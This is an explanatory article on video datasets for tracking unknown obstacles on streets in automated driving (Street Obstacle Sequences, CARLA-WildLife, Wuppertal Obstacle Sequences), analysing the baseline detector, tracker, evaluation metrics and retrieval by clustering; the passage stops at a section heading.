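# Hanno Gottschalk and the video datasets for tracking unknown street obstacles

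## What is out-of-distribution tracking, and what do the videos contain?

Out-of-distribution tracking is a computer vision task in which a program has to find objects in a video that are unlike anything in its training data and follow each one from frame to frame until it leaves the picture. Maag, Chan and colleagues introduced the task for automated driving in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (2022). The objects that matter in this setting are things on the road ahead. They also released videos on which other groups can test their methods.

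Driving software commonly interprets camera images by semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. Much of the field takes its classes from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes that uses 19 classes for evaluation. For each pixel, the network computes one probability per class, all adding up to 1, and chooses the class with the highest. The list has no "none of these" class, so if a dog or a bag is on the carriageway, the network labels its pixels as something else, such as person, car or road. Labelling them as road is the worst of these errors for a vehicle choosing its path.

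Maag and colleagues call an object out-of-distribution (OOD) if its class is missing from the network's list, like the dog, or if it belongs to a listed class but looks decisively different from that class's training examples, making a stable prediction unrealistic. In both cases they would rather have the network abstain than make an unreliable prediction. Whether an object is OOD depends on the network, so an umbrella is OOD for a model trained on the Cityscapes classes but normally not for one whose list includes umbrellas. They give no measure of "decisively", but this matters little here because the team chose objects from missing classes for the videos.

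OOD segmentation means marking the pixels that belong to such objects in a single image. A method typically computes a score for every pixel, which is high where the network seems unable to classify the pixel reliably, and marks the pixels whose score passes a threshold. It should do this without making ordinary segmentation much worse, since most images contain no such objects.

OOD tracking extends OOD detection from single images to video. The method treats each connected group of marked pixels, called a segment, as one candidate object and gives it an identifier. Ideally, the identifier stays the same from the object's first frame to its last. Maag and colleagues want to detect objects as early as possible, track them for as long as possible and outline them as precisely as possible. These goals conflict somewhat. A distant object covers few pixels, and a threshold low enough to detect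 it will probably also mark more stains and shadows.

The identifier is meant for the steps that follow perception. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) point out in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* that risk assessment and motion planning depend on locating an unknown object consistently over time. Detecting it in one frame is often only the first step.

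Maag, the first author of the 2022 paper, was then at Ruhr University Bochum and now works at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. Hanno Gottschalk and his co-authors Svenja Uhlemeyer and Kamil Kowol were at the University of Wuppertal. By September 2023, when he published *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* with Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023), Gottschalk had moved to the Technische Universität Berlin. He had earlier written with Robin Chan on flagging unknown objects and with Maag on following segments through video, and OOD tracking combines these two lines of work. He and Maag helped organise BMVC's *Workshop on Robust Recognition in the Open World* (2024), which held a challenge session on OOD tracking.

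### Why the older datasets could not test tracking

Datasets of strange objects in street scenes existed before 2022. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 datasets with labelled anomalies, including two of the new ones. It describes two ways of obtaining anomalies, neither of which produces video of a real unknown object on a real road. Some datasets add objects to existing images, as the Fishyscapes benchmark does by inserting animals and furniture into Cityscapes pictures. Others treat a known class as an anomaly, as BDD-Anomaly does by keeping every image that contains a motorcycle, train or bicycle out of the training data.

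The LostAndFound dataset, from 2016, shows 42 types of small hazards, some static and some moving, filmed while driving around the Stuttgart area. RoadObstacle21, which Chan and Uhlemeyer helped to build, has 412 test images of obstacles on roads in Germany and Switzerland. Both datasets include several images of the same scene, but Maag and colleagues argue that neither has enough labelled frames in close succession to run a tracker and check the result. They blame the cost of labelling.

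This is plainly right for RoadObstacle21, but for LostAndFound the gap is smaller than the claim suggests. According to an unofficial mirror of the data, *LostAndFoundDataset*, the set has 112 stereo video sequences with 2,104 annotated frames, roughly every tenth frame. The new real-world videos have labels on every eighth frame. The number of labelled frames per sequence differs more, with about 19 in LostAndFound and 56 in the new set. The quality of the annotations also differs. Bogdoll and colleagues describe those in LostAndFound as coarse, and some of its "unknown" objects are children and bicycles, which Cityscapes has classes for.

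StreetHazards, made in the CARLA driving simulator, has closely spaced consecutive frames and 250 different inserted objects. Most of the objects sit in the background or on ground where no car would drive. Bogdoll and colleagues add that the camera car moves inconsistently, as if someone had steered it by hand. A tracker could run on this footage, but its score would be a poor measure of how well it tracks obstacles in a vehicle's path.

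### Three sets of videos

Maag and colleagues presented two labelled datasets and a third that at first had no labels. The table gives the mean number of labelled frames per sequence.

| | Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) | CARLA-WildLife (CWL) | Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | real | simulated | real |
| Sequences | 20 | 26 | 44 |
| Object types | 13 | 18 | 7 |
| Objects | static | static | moving |
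| Labelled frames | 1,129 | 1,210 | 938, added later |
| Labelled frames per sequence | 56 | 47 | 21 |

Each clip in Street Obstacle Sequences shows the view from a vehicle as it approaches one or two objects on the street from 20 metres away. The team chose objects that could cause an accident and have no Cityscapes class: box, stool, crutch, umbrella, ball, toy, caddy, trash can, garden gnome, trash bag, bottle, bucket and scooter. The camera recorded 25 frames per second at 1920 by 1080 pixels. The labels, drawn with the annotation tool LabelMe, cover every eighth frame, or one every 0.32 seconds.

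The evaluation counts only pixels in the drivable area, each labeled as either obstacle or street. Everything outside is labeled "void" and ignored. In SOS, 76.50% of all pixels are void, 23.29% are street and 0.21% are obstacles. In a full frame, 0.21% is about 4,400 pixels, equal to a square about 66 pixels on a side. Plain accuracy is useless on data like this because obstacles make up less than 1% of the pixels that count, so a program that never flagged anything would be right more than 99% of the time.

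The labels also distinguish the individual objects and their types. For each object, the team recorded its size in labelled pixels and its distance from the camera, using markings on the street. For a car, it matters a great deal whether a method detects a bucket at 18 metres or only at 5, and the recorded distances make it possible to check this.

Maag and colleagues give no camera speed for SOS, but the frame counts suggest roughly walking pace. Bogdoll and colleagues report a total of 8,994 frames, labelled and unlabelled. Over 20 sequences, that averages about 450 frames each, or 18 seconds at 25 frames per second. If a typical clip covers the 20-metre approach and little else, the camera moved at about 1.1 metres per second, or 4 km/h. A car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in under a second and a half. The estimate is based on averages, and clips in which the vehicle stood still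 for a while would skew it.

The slow approach makes it easier to match an object from one frame to the next. The camera would advance only four or five centimetres between consecutive frames, so the object's outlines in the two frames overlap almost completely, and a tracker can match them by overlap alone. Between consecutive labelled frames, the camera advances about 36 centimetres.

The public SOS download probably contains only the 1,129 labelled images, not all 8,994 frames. It is a single 3.3-gigabyte archive on Zenodo, a public research repository, titled *Street Obstacle Sequences* (2022) and described as "images and labels", with no frame count. The first WOS archive holds only images and takes up 24.3 gigabytes. If the later WOS labels, on every eighth frame, span the same footage, that archive contains about 7,500 frames at about 3.2 megabytes each. The SOS archive works out at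 a similar 2.9 megabytes per frame if it holds only the labelled images, but under 0.4 if it holds every frame. Heavier compression could also explain the smaller size. Anyone working from the labelled frames alone has a harder matching problem than the frame rate implies, and cannot recompute the one measure in the 2022 paper that uses the frames in between.

The team also built a synthetic dataset, **CARLA-WildLife**, because filming SOS took a lot of time and a research group can obtain only a limited range of unusual objects. They added free 3D models from the Unreal Engine, the game engine CARLA runs on, to the simulator's streets. The 18 object types are plausible obstacles (traffic barrier, pylon, pallet, folded cartons, tarp, bags of concrete, wheelbarrow, backpack), sports gear (canoe, jet ski, gym bench, exercise ball) and animals that stand still (dog, pig, fox, wolf, crow, crocodile).

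The team placed every object by hand in the Unreal editor. A simulated Audi TT starts near the objects on one of eight maps and drives towards them at up to 50 km/h. A camera 1.7 metres above the ground records 10 frames per second. The average sequence is 47 frames long, or just under five seconds. At top speed the car advances 1.4 metres between frames, about thirty times the estimated distance between consecutive frames of SOS. This leaves much less overlap between frames for trackers that rely on it.

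The simulator produces labels automatically, so CWL is labeled in detail. Every pixel in every frame has a class, following the Cityscapes policy plus an OOD class. Each object keeps its own identity throughout a sequence, even next to others of its type, and up to four objects can appear in one frame. The simulator also supplies the exact distance of every pixel, which the team used to calculate each object's shortest distance to the car; SOS has no distance data this precise. The download, *CARLA Wildlife Sequences* (2022), is 4.1 gigabytes.

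CWL's synthetic images are less realistic than real footage. For example, the team switched off motion blur, so the images stay sharp at speeds where a real camera might blur them. Bogdoll and colleagues rate CWL as more realistic than StreetHazards because it uses a newer version of the Unreal Engine, though two of them, Uhlemeyer and Kowol, helped make CWL. They also warn that good results on synthetic images do not guarantee reliability on real ones.

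The **Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences** (WOS) show objects that move by themselves, mostly dogs, rolling or bouncing balls, skateboards and bags. The team filmed them with either a static or a moving camera. In the two labelled sets, only the camera moves. An object that crosses the road or bounces moves through the image in ways that can't be predicted from the car's own motion, so WOS comes closest of the three sets to what makes tracking hard.

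*Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences* (WOS) was first released in 2022 without labels, so nobody could score results on it. Maag and colleagues used it to show examples of retrieval, the search for similar objects in unlabelled recordings, but reported no numbers. Bogdoll and colleagues left it out of their survey because it had no labels. Shoeb and colleagues then labelled the videos pixel by pixel for their own retrieval experiments and made the annotations public. They counted seven object types. Varghese and colleagues report 938 labelled frames, one in every eight. Results on WOS therefore start in 2023, and the original paper has no tracking score for moving objects.

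### What the design costs

Taking the labelling policy from Cityscapes was practical because many segmentation networks are first trained on Cityscapes, so they can be tested on objects outside its classes without any changes. The policy also largely matches that of RoadObstacle21, and Bogdoll and colleagues name SOS among the few datasets similar enough to be worth pooling. But the policy leaves half of the definition untested. Every object in SOS belongs to a class that Cityscapes lacks, and the CWL objects are likewise additions to the simulator's class list. Neither dataset contains a known object with a decisively unfamiliar look, such as an overturned lorry or a pedestrian in a carnival costume, so a good score on these videos is no evidence that a method would flag one.

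The policy of using the Cityscapes list to decide what is out of distribution is also dated. Varghese and colleagues build their method on SAM 2, a segmentation model trained on far more images, and more varied ones, than any driving dataset contains. Those training images very likely included umbrellas, dogs and skateboards, so it is doubtful that these objects are still out of distribution for the model under test, even though they are not on the Cityscapes list.

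Scoring only the road focuses the evaluation on objects that a car could hit. It also makes the methods look better, because false alarms on the pavement are not counted when the evaluation uses the hand-labelled road area. Shoeb and colleagues object that a vehicle in use has no such labels and must estimate the road area itself. When they scored whole segments on the road area that their own network predicted, they found many false alarms on pavements, where objects without a Cityscapes class are common.

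Unknown objects rarely turn up in ordinary traffic, and filming truly dangerous situations would be irresponsible, so the team had to place the objects on the road. SOS and CWL show clear daytime weather and no other vehicles or people, and the objects lie mostly on open road. Other traffic would hide an obstacle for a second or two, and a tracker could lose the object's identifier when it reappears. These two datasets can hardly test for that failure.

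The number of independent cases is also small. The 1,129 labelled frames of SOS come from 20 clips with 26 tracked objects, which is why Bogdoll and colleagues call the set "highly redundant". It is safer to treat an SOS score as based on 26 cases than on a thousand images. If a method loses one more object than its rival, its share of objects tracked falls by almost four percentage points, so a difference of that size may be due to a single hard-to-track object, such as a crutch. Scores on CWL, which has 62 objects, are somewhat steadier.

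Maag and colleagues insist that the datasets are for testing and not for training. A network trained on these few gnomes and canoes could learn to spot gnomes and canoes, and its score would then not show how well it detects other unknown objects. Compliance depends on trust, because anyone can download the labels of SOS and CWL, whereas Fishyscapes and RoadObstacle21 withhold most of theirs. Maag and colleagues make limited use of the labels for training, since the filter that removes false alarms from their baseline is trained on CWL and tested on SOS, and vice versa. They also acknowledge that the rule leaves a gap. A network that processes several frames at once might do better on video than one that segments single images and links the results afterwards, but if it needs OOD examples to learn from, somebody would first have to produce new training videos.

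## How does the baseline find and follow unknown objects, and how well?

Maag and colleagues built their baseline from Gottschalk's two earlier lines of work. It first detects objects in single images and then tracks them, with no feedback from the tracker to the detector. The baseline therefore mostly tests how well single-image detection works on video.

### Training a network to be unsure

The detector comes from Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*. They started from DeepLabV3+, a common segmentation network, using weights that Nvidia had trained on Cityscapes. At each pixel the network outputs probabilities f₁ to f_q for its q = 19 classes. The softmax entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

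$$E = -\sum_{j=1}^{q} f_j \log f_j$$

The entropy is near zero if one class has almost all the probability, and it peaks at log q if all classes are equally likely. Dividing by log q puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where an even split between two classes, such as road and pavement, scores only 0.24.

Networks are often confidently wrong about objects they have never seen, so the entropy of an ordinary network is a weak alarm. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk trained theirs further on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, as a stand-in for the unknown. They left out images showing anything Cityscapes has a class for, such as people and cars, and kept 46,751. The further training minimises

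$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{Cityscapes}}\left[-\log f_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{COCO}}\left[-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\log f_j\right]$$

The first term is the usual one and is small when the correct class y gets a high probability. The second is smallest when all 19 probabilities are equal, which is also where the entropy is highest. The weight λ was 0.9. Training lasted only four rounds, each with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and 297 random COCO images, so it used at most 1,188 different pictures of "unknown" things.

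They measured the effect with the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of those objects' pixels that the method flags. A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision, and AuPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. On LostAndFound, the extra training raised AuPRC from 0.46 to 0.76. The standard overlap score for ordinary segmentation on Cityscapes fell only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89.

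### From uncertain pixels to candidate objects

Maag and colleagues applied this network to every frame, looking only at the area that the network predicted to be road. They flagged each pixel whose entropy reached a threshold, 0.72 for SOS and 0.81 for CWL, and grouped the flagged pixels into segments. If these values are on the 0-to-1 scale, as in the earlier work, a pixel has to be about as uncertain as an even split over 8 classes to be flagged on SOS, and over 11 classes on CWL.

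Maag and colleagues probably tuned the thresholds on the test data. They write only that they chose them by "hyperparameter optimization", name no separate validation videos, and ended up with a different value for each dataset. This would not be unusual. The default procedure for the benchmark in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) also picks the threshold that works best on the evaluation images. AuPRC is unaffected because it covers all thresholds, but every score for whole segments or tracks is likely to be somewhat better than a car could achieve, since a car's threshold has to be fixed before it drives.

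Many flagged segments are false alarms, so a second model selects which ones to keep, a step called meta-classification. It uses hand-made features of each segment: the entropy and two similar uncertainty measures, the segment's size and location, and how much of it is edge rather than interior, which helps because false segments are often ragged. The classifier is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability that the segment touches a real object. Maag and colleagues used the LASSO variant, which penalises large weights and so sets many weights to exactly zero. The classifier needs labels only for training.

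Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk had tested such a filter on LostAndFound. At a threshold of 0.3, their retrained network produced 8,068 false segments and overlooked 191 objects. Filtering reduced the false segments to 290 but increased the overlooked objects to 308. The resulting 598 errors were 52% fewer than those of the best unfiltered network without the extra training. However, they counted an object as found if a single pixel overlapped, and they trained the filter on other segments from the same dataset.

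They also got their best result at a much lower threshold than the 2022 baseline uses. At a threshold of 0.7, the retrained network missed 879 LostAndFound objects before any filtering. Objects in SOS cover more of the image on average, so a strict threshold may miss fewer objects there.

### Linking segments across frames

The tracker needs no training. Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk developed it for ordinary classes such as cars in *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019). It handles the segments of each frame from largest to smallest, in five steps. The pixel values below are from the 2019 paper. The 2022 version is adjusted, and Maag and colleagues do not list its settings.

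1. Segments in the same frame that lie less than 10 pixels apart count as one object. This repairs objects that the detector has broken into pieces.
2. The tracker works out how far a segment's centre moved between the previous two frames, shifts the segment by the same amount again, and looks for a new segment underneath. If it finds none, it compares centres. It adds the distance the centre would have moved to the change in that movement, and accepts the match if the sum is at most 100 pixels. A segment that moved 10 pixels to the right and then 16 scores 16 + 6 = 22 and keeps its identifier.
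3. Without any shift, the tracker checks whether the old segment covers at least 35% of the new one, or failing that, which new segment it covers best.
4. To bridge gaps, it fits a straight line through the object's centres in earlier frames and predicts where the centre should be now. A segment within 50 pixels of that point gets the old identifier back. This is meant for objects that were briefly hidden and for detections that flicker.
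5. Any segment still without an identifier receives a new one.

The tracker compares only positions and shapes, not appearance, so two objects of similar size could swap identifiers when they cross paths. Step 4 restores an object's identifier after a gap but does not fill in the missing pixels. The tracker also does not remove any detections, so if the detector flags a stain in ten successive frames, the tracker follows it as it would a real obstacle.

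### Good pixels, negative tracking score

The baseline does well at the pixel level. Its AuPRC is 85.56% on SOS and 79.54% on CWL, whereas random guessing would score about 0.9% and 0.6%, the share of road-area pixels that belong to objects. Its FPR95, the share of normal pixels it wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of object pixels, is 1.26% on SOS and 1.38% on CWL.

For whole objects the picture is worse. Mean F1 starts from the overlap between an object and the segments that touch it: their shared area divided by their combined area, with an adjustment so that one segment covering two neighbouring objects is not penalised. An object counts as found if this overlap exceeds a threshold, and a predicted segment counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on real objects. With TP for objects found, FN for objects missed and FP for false alarms,

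$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

Chan, Lis and colleagues average the F1 score over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75, and Maag and colleagues use the same definition. The baseline's mean F1 is 35.84% on SOS and 45.46% on CWL.

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) then adds identity changes:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false alarms} + \text{identity changes}}{\text{object appearances}}$$

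One object visible in 50 labelled frames makes 50 appearances. The baseline gets 0.4043 on CWL and −0.0826 on SOS. A program that never flagged anything would miss every object, raise no false alarms and score exactly 0, so by this measure the baseline on SOS is slightly worse than doing nothing. (This also suggests that nobody tuned the SOS threshold for MOTA, since a threshold too high for any pixel to reach would have scored better.)

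A method with an FPR95 of 1.26% can still score below zero, partly because road covers much more of the picture than objects do. Objects make up 0.21% of all SOS pixels and road 23.29%. At 95% recall, the correctly flagged pixels cover about 0.20% of the picture. The falsely flagged ones cover 1.26% of the road, or 0.29% of the picture, so about three in five flagged pixels are wrong. In a full frame, that 0.29% is some 6,100 pixels. They would make a single false alarm as one patch, but about sixty if scattered in specks of 100 pixels, against one or two real objects. The baseline may use a different threshold from the one that gives 95% recall, and the filter removes many specks, but the imbalance between road and object pixels remains.

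MOTA can fall below zero because there is no limit on how many false alarms count against the score. Suppose an object appears 100 times, and the method misses it 30 times, changes its identity 6 times and raises 72 false alarms. These 108 errors give a MOTA of 1 − 108/100 = −0.08, even though the method found the object in 70 of its 100 appearances.

The actual SOS counts can be partly reconstructed from the ratios in Maag and colleagues' appendix. The ratios are consistent with 1,502 object appearances, 95 identity changes, and about 1,530 misses and false alarms combined. The paper doesn't separate misses from false alarms, but the tracking length allows a rough estimate. Tracking length is the share of an object's frames in which the tracker follows it, including the unlabelled frames between labelled ones as long as the identifier persists. It is 0.55 on SOS and 0.54 on CWL. If the detector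 missed the SOS objects in roughly 45% of their appearances, around 850 of the errors were false alarms. This agrees with Maag and colleagues, who attribute the low MOTA to false segments.

The CWL results show that pixel scores are a poor guide to tracking quality. The simulated roads fill more of the picture and FPR95 is slightly higher, so at 95% recall the false pixels cover even more of the frame, about 0.45%, yet MOTA is far better. Tracking depends on how many separate segments the false pixels form and how many of these get past the filter.

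The tracker itself seems to work on these videos. Identity changes amount to 6% of appearances on SOS and 3% on CWL. Only 3 of the 26 SOS objects and 8 of the 62 CWL objects are "mostly lost", meaning tracked in less than 20% of their frames. Multiple object tracking precision (MOTP), the mean distance between the centres of matched predicted and true objects, is 12.3 pixels on SOS and 16.5 on CWL (lower is better). MOTP does not account for missed objects.

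### The false-alarm filter depends on where it was trained

In these main results, the filter used on each dataset was trained on the other. Maag and colleagues also tried training and testing the filter on the same dataset, holding out one video at a time. AuPRC and FPR95 stay the same because they are computed before the filter is applied.

| | SOS, trained on CWL | SOS, trained on SOS | CWL, trained on SOS | CWL, trained on CWL |
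|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 (%) | 35.84 | 50.27 | 45.46 | 47.60 |
| MOTA | −0.0826 | 0.3116 | 0.4043 | 0.4869 |
| MOTP (pixels) | 12.3 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Mostly tracked objects | 9 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Partially tracked objects | 14 | 13 | 30 | 22 |
| Mostly lost objects | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Tracking length | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

On SOS, mean F1 rises from 35.84% to 50.27% and MOTA from −0.0826 to 0.3116. The tracking length hardly changes, so the gain must come almost entirely from rejecting roughly 590 false alarms. Simulated streets presumably contain too few of the stains, shadows and patches found on real roads to train a filter to classify them as harmless.

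On CWL, by contrast, the filter trained on SOS throws away real objects. Training it on CWL brings them back, and ten more objects are mostly tracked. More false alarms come back too, so MOTA improves less than expected.

The better SOS result requires labelled unknown objects from the same kind of road, filmed with the same kind of camera, and a carmaker would not have these for every place its cars drive. The result may also overstate performance, because some objects appear in more than one video, so the filter can train on an object that it later meets in the test video. Maag and colleagues reply that the uncertainty features differ between videos even when the object is the same. The test examples are therefore not exact copies of the training examples, but the filter probably still benefits from having trained on the same road surface and camera. For a new city, −0.08 is the more realistic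 starting point, and 0.31 shows what a modest amount of local labelling might achieve.

### Performance by distance

The baseline gets worse as objects get further away. On SOS, AuPRC is 82.49% within 4 metres and 24.26% at 16 to 20 metres. On CWL, where objects can be further off, AuPRC falls to 1.74% between 40 and 65 metres.

This exaggerates the decline. An object at 18 metres covers about a twentieth of the pixels it covers at 4 metres. AuPRC drops when there are fewer object pixels to find, even if the detector separates them from the road just as well. Suppose a detector catches 95% of object pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the road. Its precision is 66% where objects cover 2% of the scored area, but only 9% where they cover 0.1%.

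FPR95 does not have this problem, and it shows a smaller effect of distance. On SOS it is 1.50% within 4 metres, improves to 0.69% at 8 to 12 metres, then worsens to 2.86% at 16 to 20 metres. Mean F1, with the filter trained on CWL, is highest at 4 to 8 metres (47.71%) and falls to 31.20% in the furthest band. Distant objects are therefore harder to detect, but not by the factor of more than three that AuPRC suggests. Very close objects are also difficult, which Maag and colleagues attribute to their being partly out of view. Within 4 metres, mean F1 is only 23.56% with the CWL-trained filter but 49.20% with the filter trained on SOS, so false alarms must account for much of the shortfall.

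According to Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*, an average family car at 50 km/h on a dry road needs 35 metres to stop, with 21 metres covered during the driver's 1.5-second reaction time and 14 metres during braking. The SOS videos start 20 metres from the object. A driver who first noticed the object at that distance would hit it before the brakes had done much. An automated system would have 6 metres, or just over 0.4 seconds, to detect the object, decide that it is real and start braking. The SOS scores therefore mostly describe distances at which a car at normal town speed already has little time to stop. CWL covers longer distances, and the baseline's mean F1 on CWL between 20 and 40 metres is 30.66%.

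### Which objects it finds

The differences between object types are larger still, though each SOS type has only two tracked objects. Umbrellas are the best case. Their AuPRC is 87.21% and their FPR95 0.06%, and the tracker follows them in over 99% of their frames. The crutch is the worst, with an AuPRC of 0.46%, an FPR95 of 10.46%, a mean F1 of zero and a tracking length of 0.16. On CWL, jet skis, wolves and dogs do well, while all four crows and all three sets of folded cartons are mostly lost. (The per-type results for CWL add up to twelve mostly lost objects, not the eight in the overall result, and Maag and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

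Maag and colleagues note that flat and narrow objects are hard for the baseline, and that size itself is not decisive. The crutch, the cartons and the pallets fit this pattern. This is worrying for driving, since a pallet lying flat is a much more plausible hazard than a jet ski.

AuPRC by object type needs the same caution as AuPRC by distance. Bottles score just 3.08%, almost as low as the crutch, but of the two, only the crutch is a real failure of detection. Bottles are small, so even a few false pixels sharply lower their AuPRC. Their FPR95 is 1.59%, close to the overall figure, and the tracker follows them in 69% of their frames.

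COCO may have helped with some object types. Its categories include umbrellas, bottles and sports balls, so the network had probably been trained to give uncertain predictions for a few of the objects it was later tested on. That cannot be the whole explanation, since trash cans score 86.49% and have no COCO category.

The tracker follows scooters in 69% of their frames, but false alarms bring their MOTA down to −3.57. Misses can add at most one error each time a scooter is visible, so the videos with scooters must contain more than three false alarms per appearance. Training the filter on SOS raises this score to 0.25. With the filter trained on CWL, bottles and trash bags also score below −1.5. The negative MOTA for SOS as a whole thus seems to result in good part from a few videos, perhaps because of the road surface. SOS has only 20 videos, so a few such streets are enough to determine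 whether the overall score is positive or negative.

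## How does tracking help to retrieve unknown objects from recordings?

Test vehicles record far more video than anyone can watch, let alone label. Developers want to find the unknown objects in it, either to study how the system handled them or to add labelled examples to the training data. Shoeb and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has hit a dog. The investigators would want every earlier recording in which a car encountered a dog, but a network trained on the Cityscapes classes has no dog class, so they can't search its output for dogs.

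Tracking could help retrieve unknown objects by filtering out false alarms, since many last only a few frames, and by linking a distant, blurry view of an object to a close, clear one. The method that Maag and colleagues published with the datasets in 2022 uses tracking only to filter out false alarms.

### Grouping objects by appearance

The 2022 method extends a pipeline for single images. In *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020) applied a network trained on Cityscapes to about 2,100 images from A2D2, an Audi dataset that also covers motorways and countryside. A second model estimated how well each predicted segment matched a real object's outline. They cropped the segments estimated to match poorly, used an image classifier to convert each crop into a list of numbers, and searched for the crops with the most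 similar numbers.

The method detected 77.3% of the larger tractors, a class that Cityscapes lacks. Retrieval was less successful, with the best classifier reaching a mean average precision of 52.2%, where 100% would mean that every search listed all crops of the right class first. This was partly because A2D2's classes are coarse, and one covers both trams and excavators. In one image, a trailer was labelled "tractor", presumably because earlier frames showed a tractor pulling it. Oberdiek and colleagues suggested using neighbouring frames in future work.

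Maag and colleagues adapted this pipeline to video, drawing also on a 2022 paper by Uhlemeyer, Rottmann and Gottschalk on open-world segmentation. Their method starts from the baseline's tracked segments:

1. It discards every segment that the tracker followed for fewer than 10 frames. At the full frame rate, that is 0.4 seconds in SOS and one second in CWL.
2. It crops a rectangle around each remaining segment.
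3. ResNet152, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, converts each crop into a feature vector. (The paper's introduction names a different network, DenseNet, but the method section describes ResNet152.)
4. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the vectors by keeping the directions in which they vary most. A second technique, t-SNE, then places the crops on a two-dimensional map, trying to keep similar crops close together.
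5. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN looks for dense regions on the map. Here a region counts as dense if a point has about 15 points within a distance of 4. Isolated points stay outside all clusters, and nobody has to set the number of clusters in advance.

The method does not use the tracker's identifiers after step 1. It places each crop on the map separately, so two crops from the same track can end up in different clusters.

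### Scoring the clusters

Maag and colleagues score the result in three ways. Suppose there are *n* clusters, *p* individual objects and *q* classes, and let *m(i, C)* be the number of crops of object *i* in cluster *C*. The instance score is the largest share of an object's clustered crops that sits in a single cluster, averaged over all objects:

$$CS_{inst} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\max_C m(i,C)}{\sum_C m(i,C)}$$

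The other two scores are plain averages, and lower is better for both:

$$CS_{imp} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{C} (\text{classes in } C), \qquad CS_{frag} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{y} (\text{clusters containing class } y)$$

For example, two dogs and a bucket might have ten crops each. Cluster A holds eight crops of the first dog. Cluster B holds that dog's other two crops, all ten of the second dog and four of the bucket. Cluster C holds the bucket's other six. The instance score is (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. The clusters contain one, two and one classes, an average of 1.33. The dog and bucket classes are each spread over two clusters, so the average number of clusters per class is 2.

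No single score is enough to judge the clustering, because putting everything into one cluster would give a perfect instance score and a perfect 1 for clusters per class, even though every class would be mixed together.

Each arrow in the table goes from the score without the ten-frame rule to the score with it. The first two rows are the main results. The others come from the appendix to the 2022 paper, where the baseline's false-alarm filter was trained on the same dataset as the test videos.

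| | Instance score (higher is better) | Classes per cluster (lower is better) | Clusters per class (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS, filter trained on CWL | 0.8652 → 0.8955 | 2.5217 → 1.7917 | 2.8182 → 1.9091 |
| CWL, filter trained on SOS | 0.8637 → 0.8977 | 2.8181 → 2.1739 | 2.2500 → 1.8000 |
| SOS, filter trained on SOS | 0.8779 → 0.8992 | 2.1818 → 1.7143 | 2.7273 → 2.0909 |
| CWL, filter trained on CWL | 0.8426 → 0.8627 | 2.5455 → 2.5161 | 2.9500 → 2.6500 |

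### Does tracking really improve the clusters?

The ten-frame rule scores better in all twelve comparisons. Maag and colleagues explain that tracking "tidies up" the map by removing noise. That is probably right, but the scores don't measure whether retrieval improved, because they exclude whatever the rule discards.

In the main results, the number of clustered segments falls from 1,437 to 888 on SOS (38%) and from 1,266 to 1,026 on CWL (19%). Some deleted segments were surely false alarms. Others may have been real objects that the detector caught only briefly, and losing those does not worsen any of the three scores. Deleting crops also tends to improve the scores in itself, because if the clusters stayed the same, removing a crop could never add a class to a cluster or a cluster to a class. A fair control would delete the same number of segments at random and cluster again, but Maag and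 colleagues report no such test.

When the false-alarm filter is trained on CWL instead of SOS, the baseline tracks more real objects, but all three cluster scores are worse under the ten-frame rule. Extra false alarms may explain some of this. Still, a developer looking for rare objects might well prefer messier clusters that contain more objects.

It is also unclear which classes the scores cover. All the SOS values for clusters per class are multiples of 1/11 (2.8182 is 31/11 and 1.9091 is 21/11), which suggests that the average covers only 11 of the 13 object types, though Maag and colleagues do not report this. If so, two types never appeared in a cluster, with or without the rule, and the rule did not eliminate any others. The CWL values make this less certain, because they are multiples of 1/20 and CWL has only 18 types. Perhaps a background label such as road counts as a class there.

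The scores are also not quite consistent with each other. Classes per cluster times the number of clusters should equal clusters per class times the number of classes, because both products count the pairings of a class with a cluster. In the example with the dogs and the bucket, both products are 4. For SOS without the rule, they are 58 and, assuming 11 classes, 31. The two scores must therefore be based on different labels, possibly because classes per cluster includes the background labels under false alarms.

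The results also depend on chance, because t-SNE produces a different map on every run. Maag and colleagues note this but report only one value per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. A drop from 2.5455 to 2.5161 classes per cluster could easily be due to chance, though the drop from 2.5217 to 1.7917 on SOS is harder to explain that way.

For the WOS videos, which were still unlabelled, Maag and colleagues raised the minimum track length to 25 frames and inspected the clusters by eye. Each of the three dogs in the videos formed its own cluster, which covered several sequences and different postures and surroundings. The method therefore matched each dog across sequences but did not group the three dogs together. Other clusters consisted of human legs, pavements and shadows, which were false alarms that remained despite the 25-frame minimum.

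### Searching with words

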